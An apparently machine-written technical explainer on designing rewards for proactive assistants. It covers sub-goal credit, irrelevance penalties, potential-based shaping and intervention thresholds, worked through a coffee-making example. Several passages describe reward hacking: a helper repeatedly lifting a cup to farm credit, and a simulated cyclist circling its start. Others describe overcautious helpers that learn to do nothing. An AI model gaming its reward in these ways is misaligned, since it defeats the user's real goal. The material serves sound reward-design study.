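# Reward design for proactive assistance: crediting correct sub-goals and penalising irrelevant actions

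## Proactive assistance and why its reward is a stand-in

A proactive assistant is a robot or computer program that helps a person without waiting for a request. It observes what the person is doing, infers what they are trying to achieve, and decides whether to step in. Most assistants still wait for the person to state a task and then carry it out, which *PASK* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls the "you ask, I answer" mode.

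Designers often train proactive assistants with reinforcement learning, which needs a numerical score for the assistant's behaviour. Ideally the score would measure the *true objective*, which is how much better off the person is with the assistant than without it. Designers can seldom measure that during training, so they use a *proxy reward* based on things they can count. The assistant earns credit for each part of the person's task it completes and loses some for actions irrelevant to the task.

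The problem is the same for a robot that lays a table and for an agent that reads a calendar. Proactive software reached a mass market in 2026. Lowyat.NET's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Duet Personal Agent To Rival OpenAI Dots, Meta Muse* describes an agent that lists the day's tasks each morning and monitors the user's apps and messages, but needs approval to make a payment or send an email. Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* cites figures from the data provider Sensor Tower that more than 10 million people had downloaded Muse about a month after its release. The assistant under training, robot or software, is the *helper*. The person it serves, or the simulated person who replaces them in training, is the *user*.

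### Acting without an instruction

A system is proactive when it makes a decision that the user's instruction left open. Speaking first is not enough, so *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) excludes a timer that the user set in advance, because the user's rule fully determines when it goes off. An agent that receives a vague request and decides whether to carry it out or ask what the user meant can qualify. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who is debugging code when a calendar notice announces a research meeting in ten minutes. The agent finds the notes from the previous meeting and suggests a recap. In another example, the user asks the agent to fix a parsing error, and the agent also finds and fixes a separate defect in the same program.

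Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, grade assistance by how much the robot has to infer. A reactive robot knows the user's goal and how the user will pursue it. A collaborating robot knows the goal but has to predict the user's next moves. In unprompted assistance, the robot knows neither and has only the current scene and the user's past actions.

The lack of an instruction affects the reward as well as the helper's choices. If someone asks for milk, checking whether there is milk on the table is a fair test of success. Without a request, the designer has to decide what would have been worth doing. Patel and Chernova therefore treat proactive assistance as a problem of value alignment, which means making a machine's aims match a person's values.

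A proactive assistant can fail by doing nothing when the user needs help, or by acting when it should not. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, calls these errors "false passivity" and "unwarranted intervention". In one of its failure cases, an agent wrongly assumed that the user wanted to shop, opened a shopping app and began navigating through it without asking. An assistant that only follows instructions can misread a request, but it has far fewer chances to act on one the user never made.

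Which error is more common depends on how often the helper acts. In *HALO* (2026), an evaluation of proactive agents, 2,188 of 3,575 rejected responses (61.2%) were premature or too forceful. However, a response could count as wrongly inactive only if the agent had chosen to do nothing, so an agent that rarely holds back has few chances to make that mistake.

Staying silent can also be a mistake. *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026) notes that learners often do not ask for help when they need it, and one participant valued a warning that arrived before they had noticed their own mistake. The tutor in that study was very cautious, waiting after 96% of its analyses and sending nothing to eight of the 40 participants. Those who did get messages found them supportive, though this may be because they received only about four each. Current language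 models seem to have difficulty both helping well and staying silent when they should. Xie and colleagues found that many were good at one but not both. A reward therefore has to penalise missed chances to help as well as wrong actions, because an assistant penalised only for wrong actions will learn to do nothing.

### Reinforcement learning when the goal is hidden

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning from results how to make a series of decisions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the standard description. An agent in a given *state*, or present situation, chooses an *action* by following its *policy*, a rule that maps states to actions. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, a single number. One run from start to finish is an *episode*. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards over an episode.

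Designers often multiply a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, which slightly favours finishing sooner. For short tasks of known length, $\gamma$ can be 1, so the rewards are simply added up.

A proactive helper can't see the whole state, as the agent does in the simplest version, because part of the state is in the user's head. In *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023), a simulated household robot sees every object in the home and every action of the user, but not the user's goal. It has to keep a *belief*, a set of probabilities over the goals the user might have, and revise it as the user acts. Calculating this belief exactly is infeasible in most realistic problems, so the robot keeps a handful of candidate goals, predicts what the user would do next under each, and discards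 a candidate when the user does something else.

The reward in their formulation reflects the uncertainty. Given the user's past actions $\Gamma$, the helper's expected reward for action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$R_H(s,a\mid\Gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{p(g\mid\Gamma)}\big[\mathbb{1}(s=g)\big] - c_H(a).$$

The first term is the probability that the present state satisfies the user's goal $g$, and $c_H(a)$ is the cost of the action. Uncertainty can make a modest action the best one. In one example, the robot has seen the user pick up two forks and infers that two places need to be set, but it cannot tell whether they should be at the dining table or the coffee table. It hands the user two plates and lets the user decide where to put them.

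In a simulator, the designer draws a goal, gives it to the simulated user, and has the training program score the helper against it, while the helper sees only the user's behaviour. Research on *assistance games* instead assumes that the human and assistant share one reward that only the human knows. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) extends this research.

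### The true objective: better off than without the helper

Reaching the user's goal is still not quite what the designer wants. The user might have reached it alone in the same time, or might have had to work around the helper to get there. Patel and Chernova handle this by comparing two histories. Let $\xi$ be the sequence of states and actions that occurs with the robot present, and $\xi'$ the sequence that would have occurred in its absence. Each goal the user completes has a value, which depends on circumstances (a cooked meal is worth more to someone hungry), and each action has a cost in effort. With $V$ for total value, $C_h$ for the human's total cost and $C_r$ for the robot's,

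$$\Delta V = V(\xi) - V(\xi'),$$

$$\Delta C = \big(C_h(\xi)+C_r(\xi)\big) - \big(C_h(\xi')+C_r(\xi')\big).$$

The true objective is the change in value achieved minus the change in effort, $\Delta V - \Delta C$. Researchers often count the robot's wear and battery charge as zero because they are small compared with human effort.

The helper can raise this quantity by reducing the effort of something the user would have done anyway, which makes $\Delta C$ negative. It can also raise $\Delta V$ by completing a goal that would have gone undone or by freeing time for another one. A wrong action raises $\Delta C$ because the user has to undo it or redo the job. A helper that does nothing scores zero, provided that its presence does not change what the user does.

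$\Delta V - \Delta C$ is hard to compute during training because the user's satisfaction is private. Debard, Dibangoye and colleagues (2019), in *Learning 3D Navigation Protocols on Touch Interfaces with Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained software to turn finger gestures into movements through a 3D scene. They wanted to maximise user satisfaction but found it "not easily measurable", so they rewarded closeness to a set destination instead. Asking users was impractical because reinforcement learning typically needs millions or billions of interactions when the observations are complex, and no one will answer a question after each of them. They acknowledged that a high reward is necessary for a good interface but does not guarantee one, and that only people can judge the result.

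Designers can try to infer satisfaction from what users do next. In *Reward-Driven Interaction*, Shen (2025), working on an industrial dialogue system at Baidu, writes that labels made this way are noisy, miss dissatisfaction caused by speech-recognition errors, and are scarce for the many kinds of request that users rarely make. A user's acceptance of an offer is also weak evidence of satisfaction. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), the simulated user accepts a plan when they believe it will serve one of their goals, before the plan has run.

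Some effects of help also appear late, as when a user discovers an hour afterwards that the helper put something where they would never look. Effort is also hard to score because it includes physical work, how much the user minds or enjoys a chore, the trouble of dealing with the robot, and the nuisance of having it in the way. Patel and Chernova describe these components as personal and dependent on context, and in their simulated tests they gave nearly every user action the same cost.

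The hardest quantity to obtain is $\xi'$, because a given morning in a kitchen happens only once, either with the helper or without it. A simulator can run the same morning both ways, but the comparison is then only as accurate as its simulation of the person.

### The basic proxy reward

The usual answer is to drop the comparison and count events in the episode that did occur. A *sub-goal* is one checkable part of the user's task, such as "the cup is on the table". In its basic form the proxy reward for an episode is

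$$R = a \times (\text{correct sub-goals newly completed}) - b \times (\text{irrelevant actions}) - c \times (\text{steps taken}).$$

The weight $a$ is the *sub-goal credit*. The weight $b$ is the *irrelevance penalty*, deducted for an action that serves none of the user's sub-goals, and $c$ is a small deduction that discourages wandering. "Newly" means that a sub-goal earns credit once, when the helper's action makes it true.

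Suppose a user is making coffee, which has three sub-goals: cup on the table, milk on the table, and machine switched on. The helper cannot yet tell whether the user is making coffee or tea. Tea would need the same cup and milk, but the kettle instead of the machine. Carrying an object to the table takes four steps (walk to it, pick it up, walk to the table, put it down), and switching on an appliance takes two. An *action* in the formula includes all of its steps, so fetching a teapot is one action and four steps. Waiting carries no penalty. The weights are $a = 1$, $b = 0.5$ and $c = 0.01$, with no discounting.

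In the helpful episode, the helper brings the cup and the milk, which are right for either drink, and then waits. Suppose it initially gives coffee and tea equal probability, and that the user reaches for the coffee tin nine times in ten when making coffee and once in ten when making tea. When the user reaches for the tin, the probability of coffee rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the helper switches on the coffee machine. In the idle episode, the helper does nothing and the user makes the coffee alone. In the meddling episode, the helper guesses tea at the start, switches on the kettle, brings a teapot, and then brings the cup.

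The example is small enough to work out the true objective. The user gets the coffee in every episode, so $\Delta V = 0$. Each of the user's steps counts as one unit of effort, and the helper's steps count as zero. In the helpful episode, the user saves all ten steps that the three sub-goals take. In the meddling episode, the cup saves the user four steps, but the user spends six returning the teapot and switching off the kettle.

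| Episode | Correct sub-goals | Irrelevant actions | Steps | Proxy reward $R$ | $\Delta V - \Delta C$, in user steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 3 | 0 | 10 | 3 − 0 − 0.10 = 2.90 | +10 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meddling | 1 | 2 | 10 | 1 − 1 − 0.10 = −0.10 | −2 |

The proxy ranks the episodes correctly, but its rewards are not proportional to the steps saved or added. The helpful episode earns 0.29 for each step it saves the user, whereas the meddling one loses only 0.05 for each step it adds. A helper that is unsure of the goal weighs possible gains against possible losses, so with these weights it will act on a guess more readily than the user would like.

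### When the proxy tracks the true objective

The formula gives good guidance under three assumptions, and the coffee example shows what happens when each one fails. Any difference between the proxy reward and the true objective is a *mis-specification*, whether or not the helper exploits it.

The list of sub-goals has to be complete. Suppose this user takes sugar, but the designer left it off the list. A helper that brings the sugar saves the user four steps but scores −0.54, losing 0.5 for an irrelevant action and 0.04 for the walking, so training will teach it to leave the sugar in the cupboard.

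The credit for each sub-goal must also roughly match the effort it saves the user. Fetching the milk saves four steps and switching on the machine saves two, yet both earn 1. If the user is already reaching for the switch, a helper that gets there first still earns 1, even though it saves them only a single press. The formula has no term for what the user was about to do, because that depends on what would have happened without the helper, which the designer gave up trying to observe.

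The last assumption is that each penalty matches the harm done. Switching on the kettle lowers the helper's reward by 0.52 whether the user turns it off at once or it boils dry and burns out. Even when nothing breaks, lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the meddling episode's score to +0.10, which is better than staying idle, although the episode still leaves the user two steps worse off.

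## Giving credit for correct sub-goals

To give credit for sub-goals, the reward designer must decide which conditions count as part of the user's task, how much each is worth, and when to give the credit. If a helper gets credit every time a cup lands on the table, it earns more reward by repeatedly lifting the cup and putting it down than by helping with the coffee.

### Who decides what is correct

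In a simulator, the designer specifies the correct goal. *Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2021) presents a challenge for simulated household helpers in which each goal is a list of *predicates* with counts. A predicate is a true-or-false statement about the home. For example, the goal of putting two plates and a wine glass on the dinner table becomes `ON(plate, dinnertable): 2` and `ON(wineglass, dinnertable): 1`. Any plate will do, because a predicate names a class of object rather than a particular one. The challenge has 30 types of predicate, covering five household activities such as setting a table and washing dishes.

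The coffee task translates directly into `ON(cup, table): 1`, `ON(milk, table): 1` and `SWITCHED_ON(machine): 1`. If the user has a guest, the first count rises to 2, and a second cup earns credit but a third does not. With $N_i$ for the number of objects that predicate $i$ requires and $n_i(s)$ for the number that satisfy it in state $s$, the number of sub-goals completed is

$$\sum_i \min\big(n_i(s),\,N_i\big).$$

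During training, the simulator gives the helper the user's true goal. In the test, the helper has to infer the goal from one recording of the user doing the same task in a different apartment. The online version of the challenge, which Puig and colleagues built to test NOPA, removes the recording as well, so the helper has to work out the goal while the user is pursuing it. Stocking the fridge means putting in three to seven items drawn from salmon, apples, cupcakes and puddings, which allows 315 different goals. Setting the table allows only 12, but the helper still has to find out how many people are eating, which glasses they want and which table they will use.

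The original challenge scores an episode of $T$ steps without any credit for partial progress:

$$R=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\mathbb{1}(s_t=s_g)-0.004\big],$$

where $s_g$ is the goal state. The episode ends when the user's whole goal is complete or after 250 steps, so failure scores −1 and finishing at step 125 scores 0.5. This is a clean definition of success but a poor teacher, because a learner that acts at random will hardly ever see the reward for finishing. Puig and colleagues therefore split the helper into a high-level part that picks one predicate as the current sub-goal and a low-level part that carries it out. When they trained both parts by reinforcement learning, the helper chose reasonable sub-goals and usually picked up the right object, but then failed to put it in the right place. It did no better than a helper acting at random.

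A competent helper with the wrong list is worse than a clumsy one. A planner pursuing a randomly chosen goal often undid what the user had just done, and its goal conflicted with the user's in 40% of episodes. A partly correct list can also do damage. On tasks that mixed two activities, 68% of the predicates that the helper inferred were right, and it found 64% of the true ones. *Watch-And-Help* reports that the simulated user finished 95.4% of these tasks alone but only 88.6% with the helper, even though the help produced an average speedup of 0.21. (Speedup is the time taken alone divided by the time taken with the helper, minus 1.)

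In 90 trials with 12 participants, the helper with random goals had a higher success rate with real people than with the simulated user. The participants noticed the conflict and moved on to other parts of the task, whereas the simulated user could keep competing with the helper for the same object until time ran out. A helper trained only with that simulated user would therefore learn to overestimate the harm of pursuing the wrong goals.

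The list also leaves out some helpful actions. When the helper opens a cupboard, the user can see what is inside and stops searching elsewhere. According to *Watch-And-Help*, this is the main reason even random actions sometimes speed up the task, yet no predicate gives credit for it.

Instead of using a written list, a system can infer the sub-goals from what people do. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action with a Bayesian Nonparametric Subgoal* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2016) studied a simulated warehouse where workers collect items on the way to a delivery point. If a worker makes a detour to pick up an item, it was probably on the worker's list, but the worker may have picked up an item on the shortest route by coincidence. The paper's model assumes that workers plan roughly efficient routes, and looks for the smallest set of item lists that explains several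 deliveries together. Its conclusions correlated at 0.97 with those of 29 people who saw the same routes, compared with 0.64 for a version that analysed each delivery separately.

Nakahashi and colleagues then gave the inferred lists to a simulated helper. For each item, the helper added up the probabilities of all the lists containing it, and fetched the item once the total passed a set value. After only a few observed deliveries, it did almost as well as a helper that knew the true lists. The warehouse was very simple, though, with nine items and workers who never made mistakes. In a kitchen, if a user took out the wrong jar by accident, the model would count this as evidence for a sub-goal the user doesn't have.

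### What a sub-goal is worth

The basic reward pays 1 for every sub-goal, however much or little it helps. Puig and colleagues value help in NOPA by the time it saves. If the user would reach sub-goal $e$ in $L_M(e)$ steps and the helper could reach it in $L_H(e)$, the benefit of helping is

$$\max\big(L_M(e)-L_H(e),\,0\big).$$

NOPA estimates $L_M$ by predicting the user's next 15 steps under each of 20 candidate goals and noting when the sub-goal first comes true. A sub-goal that appears only in a final goal, beyond those 15 steps, gets a fixed estimate of 100.

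Suppose the user in the coffee example plans to fetch the cup, then the milk, and then switch on the machine.

| Sub-goal | $L_M$: when the user would reach it | $L_H$: when the helper could | Benefit under NOPA's rule | User's own work on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on table | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Milk on table | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Machine on | 10 | 2 | 8 | 2 |

The rule fixes one fault of the basic reward. The helper gains nothing by trying to press the switch first when the user is already reaching for it, because the user needs one step and the helper needs two. But the rule also values the machine at twice as much as the milk, even though the user finishes only two steps sooner if the helper takes over the machine and four steps sooner if it takes over the milk. This happens because $L_M$ for the machine includes the eight steps the user will first spend on the cup and the milk.

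The full value function adds the helper's uncertainty and two costs:

$$V(s,e)=w_r\,p(e)\max\big(L_M(e)-L_H(e),0\big)-w_c\,L_H(e)-w_m\big(D(s_0,\hat s(e))-D(s_0,s)\big).$$

$p(e)$ is the share of candidate goals or predicted paths that include the sub-goal. The second term penalises the helper's own steps. In the third, $D$ measures how different two states of the home are, $s_0$ is the state at the start of the episode, and $\hat s(e)$ is the state after the helper completes the sub-goal. This term penalises each further change to the home and rewards reversing one. For example, if the helper has picked up a fork that nobody needs, it is rewarded for returning the fork because the home becomes more like it was at the start.

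Puig and colleagues set the three weights to 1, 1 and 5. In the coffee example, if $D$ counts each moved or switched object as one difference and the helper is certain of the goal, the machine scores 8 − 2 − 5 = 1 and the milk scores 4 − 4 − 5 = −5, so the helper would leave the milk in the fridge. In NOPA's own tasks, a four-step errand for a sub-goal with the default estimate of 100 steps has a benefit of 96, far more than the deductions. Weights that suit a long task can therefore stop the helper from taking useful actions in a short one.

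The planner also considers intermediate conditions along the user's predicted path. For example, when the user was standing beside the fridge, the helper handed them an apple instead of walking over to put it inside, even though "apple in the user's hand" would never be a final goal condition.

In 100 test episodes in apartments not used in training, NOPA gave a larger speedup than any competing method. These methods included a planner that pursued only the most probable goal and one that pursued the most common sub-goal across randomly sampled goals. A helper that knew the true goal reached a speedup of 1.29, meaning the task took about 44% of the time the user would need alone. Removing the term for putting things back made the help only slightly slower, but caused 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the home.

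Puig and colleagues also ran 40 trials in which 10 people controlled the user. The methods they tried ranked in the same order as with the simulated user, and NOPA's speedup was not significantly different ($p=0.40$). The speedup comparison covered only ten episodes, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

NOPA uses this function to choose its next sub-goal and does not train a policy on it. A designer could use the same quantity as a reward, which would be closer to the true objective than a flat credit of 1. However, if the simulator underestimates how quickly people find their own milk, the reward for bringing it would be too high.

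### Credit when the goal is uncertain

A helper that is unsure of the goal can work out what an action would be worth under each possible goal and weight the results by probability:

$$Q(a)=\sum_i p_i\,V(a\mid g_i).$$

*MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for a helper in a grid world, where the user wants to bring two coloured blocks together and the helper has to guess which two. For household tasks, it uses NOPA's planner, which applies the probability only to the benefit.

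With the weights from the basic reward (1 for a correct sub-goal, 0.5 off for an irrelevant action, 0.01 off per step), the coffee example gives these values:

| Action | If coffee | If tea | Coffee 50%, tea 50% | Coffee 90%, tea 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the milk | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Switch on the machine | 0.98 | −0.52 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Switch on the kettle | −0.52 | 0.98 | 0.23 | −0.37 |

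Milk is worth the same whichever drink the user is making, so the helper fetches it first. If coffee had a 51% probability, a helper that considered only the most probable goal would treat coffee as certain. It would value the machine at 0.98 and the milk at 0.96, and switch on the machine first because that takes fewer steps. Probability-weighted credit lowers the machine's value to about 0.25. That is still positive, so whether such a weak guess is worth making depends on the irrelevance penalty, which sets the intervention threshold.

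The weighting is only as good as the probabilities. Zhang and colleagues train a language model to produce them without ever giving it the user's true goal. The model proposes several goals $g_i$ with probabilities $q_i$, and its reward depends on how well they explain what the user has done so far:

$$R=\sum_i q_i\big[\log P(\text{actions}\mid g_i)+\log P(g_i)\big]-\sum_i q_i\log q_i.$$

The first part of the reward is high when the proposed goals make the user's actions likely and are plausible in themselves. The second is the *entropy* of the probabilities, which is higher when the model spreads them out. This reward trains only the guessing, and the planner does the helping afterwards.

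The entropy term keeps training from pushing the model towards false certainty. In the coffee example, the correct probability of coffee rises from 50% to 90% once the user has reached for the coffee tin. A model that answers 90% scores −0.69, the highest possible score, while answering 100% scores −0.80 and answering 50% scores −1.20. Without the entropy term, the 90% answer would score −1.02 and the 100% answer would still score −0.80, so training would favour the 100% answer. In the household tests, removing the term cut the 19.1% speedup to 5.2%, and letting the model propose only one goal cut it to 10.3%.

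The plausibility term guards against models scoring well by proposing a goal that includes every object in the kitchen, which would explain almost any action the user takes. Zhang and colleagues have a larger language model judge whether each goal makes sense, so a goal such as putting an apple in the dishwasher scores lower. Removing this check lowered the speedup by only two points, to 17.0%, which could be noise with 16 test episodes.

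The trained model, Qwen3-4B, was small, with about 4 billion parameters, and gave a speedup of only 2.3% before training. Two much larger commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, reached 9.4% and 17.7% without further training. In the grid world, neither gave any speedup, because their guesses kept changing and the helper kept turning round before it had picked anything up. The household speedups can't be compared directly with NOPA's, because Zhang and colleagues' helper could see only part of the home and had different tasks.

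Twelve students then took the user's place in four household tasks. The trained model gave a speedup of 19.7% (standard error 6.3 points), not significantly different from Gemini-3-Flash's 23.4%. The untrained small model averaged 2.6% and slowed people down on two of the four tasks, by 18.5% in the worse case. All the helpers used the same planner, so the differences came from how well they guessed the user's goal.

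### When to pay the credit

The basic reward credits "newly completed" sub-goals, a condition that is easy to implement incorrectly. If the program gives 1 whenever "the cup is on the table" changes from false to true, the helper can bring the cup, then repeatedly lift it and put it down again. Each loop takes two steps and earns 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, so three loops earn more than the 2.90 that the helper could earn by completing all three sub-goals. Subtracting the irrelevance penalty of 0.5 each time the helper lifts the cup still leaves 0.48 per loop.

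Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts an early example from reinforcement learning in which Randløv and Alstrøm tried to teach a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

One remedy is *one-time credit*, where the program records which sub-goals it has rewarded and doesn't reward them again. The state given to the helper must include this record. Otherwise, the same action in the same kitchen would sometimes earn 1 and sometimes 0, and the helper couldn't observe why. One-time credit stops the loop, but the helper keeps its point even if it later takes the cup away.

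*Potential-based shaping* deals with both problems. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which says how far along the task is. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ then adds

$$F=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to whatever reward the task already has. If $\Phi$ is the number of sub-goals that currently hold and there is no discounting ($\gamma=1$), putting the cup on the table adds 1 and removing it subtracts 1. Leaving the irrelevance penalty aside, the three schemes compare as follows while the episode is running:

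| Scheme | Fetch the cup | Each further loop | Total after ten loops | Fetch the cup, then take it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit at every completion | 0.96 | +0.98 | 10.76 | 0.95 |
| One-time credit | 0.96 | −0.02 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.96 | −0.02 | 0.76 | −0.05 |

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding $F$ never changes which policy is best. The reason is that the potentials cancel. Over an episode of $T$ steps, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the two ends remain:

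$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, which leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$. The helper can't influence where the episode starts, so shaping shifts every policy's total reward by the same amount and preserves their ranking. They also showed that, apart from rescaling the original reward, potential differences are the only additions that are safe in general. Any other kind of added reward makes a worse policy look best in some tasks.

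Setting the final potential to zero means that, at the end of the episode, the helper loses all the credit it has collected through $\Phi$. Shaping therefore cannot be the whole reward. If a designer gives sub-goal credit only in this form, and the only other term is the penalty for steps, the best policy is to do nothing. The helper also needs an underlying reward, such as 3 points for a finished coffee, which shaping makes easier to find by giving early signs of progress. If the designer left out the final deduction, the helper would earn 1 point for each sub-goal that still holds at the end. That may be a sensible reward, but it is a new objective and the proof no longer covers it.

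A good potential approximates the reward still to come. Klassen describes a test in which an agent had to collect four flags in order before going to a final square. Each flag raised the potential by a fifth of the journey's estimated length, and the state recorded the flags collected so far. In the coffee example, we can similarly set $\Phi$ to minus the number of steps the user still has to take. It starts at −10, rises to −6 with the cup, to −2 with the milk and to 0 with the machine. The helper's early credit is then 4, 4 and 2, the number of steps each sub-goal saves the user.

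Shaping rewards changes in the state regardless of who makes them. If the user fetches the cup, the helper's reward goes up by 1 although it did nothing, and if the user picks up the cup to drink, the reward goes down again, which makes learning noisier. Rewarding only the sub-goals that the helper completes itself would avoid this noise, but that reward is no longer a difference in potential, and it gives the helper a reason to get to the switch before the user does.

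### What shaping leaves uncorrected

The guarantee holds even when the underlying reward is wrong, so the designer has to correct the underlying reward itself. For example, the helper loses 0.54 for bringing the sugar that the designer forgot to list. If the designer adds sugar to the potential but not to the underlying list, the helper gains 1 when it brings the sugar and loses 1 at the end, so it is still 0.54 worse off than if it had not brought it.

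The same applies to the other faults of the basic reward. If it gives too much credit for the machine or too small a penalty for a burnt-out kettle, shaping will make the helper learn the wrong behaviour faster.

The result still holds when the helper does not know the user's goal. The potentials cancel for each goal separately, so the training program can use the true goal to compute $\Phi$ while the helper sees only the user's behaviour.

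The problem is harder when the user learns at the same time as the helper, because the best policy for each depends on what the other does. In 2011, Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the result to several learners, showing that potential-based shaping does not alter the *Nash equilibria*, the combinations of policies where no learner can do better by changing only its own. The earlier argument still applies because each learner faces an ordinary single-learner problem when the others' policies are held fixed, so shaping leaves its best policy unchanged.

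Their guarantee is weaker than the original, because a task can have several equilibria and shaping can affect which one the learners reach. In the kitchen, the helper might always fetch the milk while the user fetches the cup, or the other way round. Both arrangements are stable, but the first is much more helpful if the milk is heavy and the user has a bad back.

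## Penalising irrelevant, mistimed and unneeded actions

The basic reward has a single penalty for wrong actions, the irrelevance penalty of 0.5. Xie and colleagues' objective for PASK similarly subtracts a single penalty for "unnecessary, mistimed, or misaligned intervention" from the usefulness of the help. A single penalty is simple to tune, but it covers very different harms. A helper that brings an unwanted teapot adds a few steps for the user. One that speaks while the user is counting scoops of coffee makes them start again, and one that orders milk on the user's card spends money without permission. A training program also needs different information to detect each of these harms.

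### Six kinds of wrong action

| Error | Coffee example | How a training program can detect it | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant action | Bringing a teapot | The action neither completes a true sub-goal nor brings one closer | The user has to undo it or work around it |
| Mistimed action | Taking out the milk an hour early | The action falls outside the period when it is useful | The help spoils, or comes too late |
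| Unneeded help | Pressing the switch as the user reaches for it | A simulated run without the helper gets there about as soon | The user loses control or practice and gains little |
| Impossible action | Grasping at milk inside a closed fridge | The simulator reports a failure | The helper wastes its own time |
| Interruption | Speaking while the user counts scoops | The program counts messages and times the user's return to the task | The user loses concentration |
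| Unauthorised action | Ordering milk on the user's card | The program checks a record of what the user has permitted | The user loses money, privacy or control |

Irrelevant actions are hard to detect because a necessary action may not complete a sub-goal itself. The helper has to open the fridge to fetch the milk, but a program that checks the list of sub-goals after every action will penalise opening it because that completes none of them. The program must instead check whether the action shortens the route to a sub-goal, or wait until the errand is over before penalising anything.

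Any penalty for impossible actions should be very small. Suppose one in ten of an untrained helper's attempts completes a sub-goal, earning a reward of 1, and the rest fail because the object is out of reach or the helper's hands are full. If each failure carries a penalty of 0.5, the average reward per attempt is 0.1 − 0.45 = −0.35, and the helper learns to stand still before it learns to grasp anything. If each attempt carries only the usual step penalty of 0.01, the average is +0.09. If the simulator can identify impossible actions in advance, the designer can remove them from the helper's choices instead of penalising them.

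*Proactive Service Agents* proposes giving each need an ideal moment and a period around it in which help is still useful. The program matches each need to at most one action within its period, so a second reminder about the same meeting counts as a false alarm. It also records whether the matched action came before or after the ideal moment, so the designer can penalise early and late help differently. Although their objective has a single penalty, Xie and colleagues separate some of these errors in training by using a fixed rule to check the timing and a language model to score, from 1 to 5, how necessary the help was.

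Unneeded help is the hardest class to set a penalty for, because it completes a correct sub-goal. The user in the coffee example could make the coffee alone, so by a strict definition all of the helper's work is unneeded, even though it saves ten steps. Someone late for work would want that help, but someone relearning to use a hand after a stroke might not. Smart Help, a simulated household benchmark, gives unneeded help its own penalty, but whether a designer should do so depends on whether the user cares more about saving time or getting practice.

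### How sure the helper must be

Every penalty implies a level of confidence at which acting becomes worthwhile. Let $p$ be the probability that an action is right, $B$ its benefit if it is right, and $C$ its cost if it is wrong. Staying idle is worth zero, so the helper should act when

$$pB-(1-p)C>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{C}{B+C}.$$

This probability is the *intervention threshold*. If the reward also deducts $M$ for missing a real need, staying idle is worth $-pM$ and the threshold falls:

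$$pB-(1-p)C>-pM,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{C}{B+C+M}.$$

In the coffee example, switching on the machine earns 0.98 if the user wants coffee and loses 0.52 if they want tea, so the helper gains on average by acting when the probability of coffee is above 0.52/1.50, or about 35%. For the user, a correct switch saves two steps and a wrong one adds two, so the threshold should be 50%. Between 35% and 50%, the helper acts on guesses that on average leave the user worse off. Raising the irrelevance penalty to 0.96 would make the two thresholds equal for this action.

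A much larger penalty stops the helper from acting at all. The table shows the threshold for the machine and what the helper does before and after the user reaches for the coffee tin. Reaching for the tin raises the probability of coffee from 50% to 90%.

| Irrelevance penalty | Threshold | At 50% | At 90% | Threshold with $M=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35% | Acts | Acts | 26% |
| 1 | 51% | Idle | Acts | 41% |
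| 4 | 80% | Idle | Acts | 73% |
| 10 | 91% | Idle | Idle | 87% |

At a penalty of 10, the helper still brings the cup and the milk because both drinks need them. But if there is a 5% chance that the user came into the kitchen for something else, a penalty of 20 makes the helper do nothing, because the threshold for fetching the milk is then 95.4%, just above the 95% probability that the user wants it.

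A penalty for missed needs can correct this. With $M=0.5$, the helper facing a penalty of 10 acts again at 90%. In a single decision, raising $M$ has the same effect as raising $B$ by the same amount, because the formula only adds them together. A separate $M$ is useful when the designer wants to penalise missing some needs more heavily, such as those the user could not have met alone.

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research set out this reasoning for software assistants in 1999, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. His program LookOut read an email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and compared the expected value of acting with that of doing nothing. LookOut could also ask the user, which gave it two probability thresholds. It did nothing below the lower one, asked between them, and acted above the higher one. Horvitz also let the values depend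 on the user's attention, and LookOut learned to wait longer before offering help when the email was longer.

*Proactive Service Agents* extends the rule to any number of actions. If action $i$ is worth $u_{i0}$ when the user has no need and gains $d_i$ as the probability of need rises from 0 to 1, then actions $i$ and $j$ are equally good at

$$p_{ij}=\frac{u_{i0}-u_{j0}}{d_j-d_i}.$$

For idling, $u_{i0}=0$ and $d_i=-M$. For acting, $u_{j0}=-C$ and $d_j=B+C$, which gives the threshold above.

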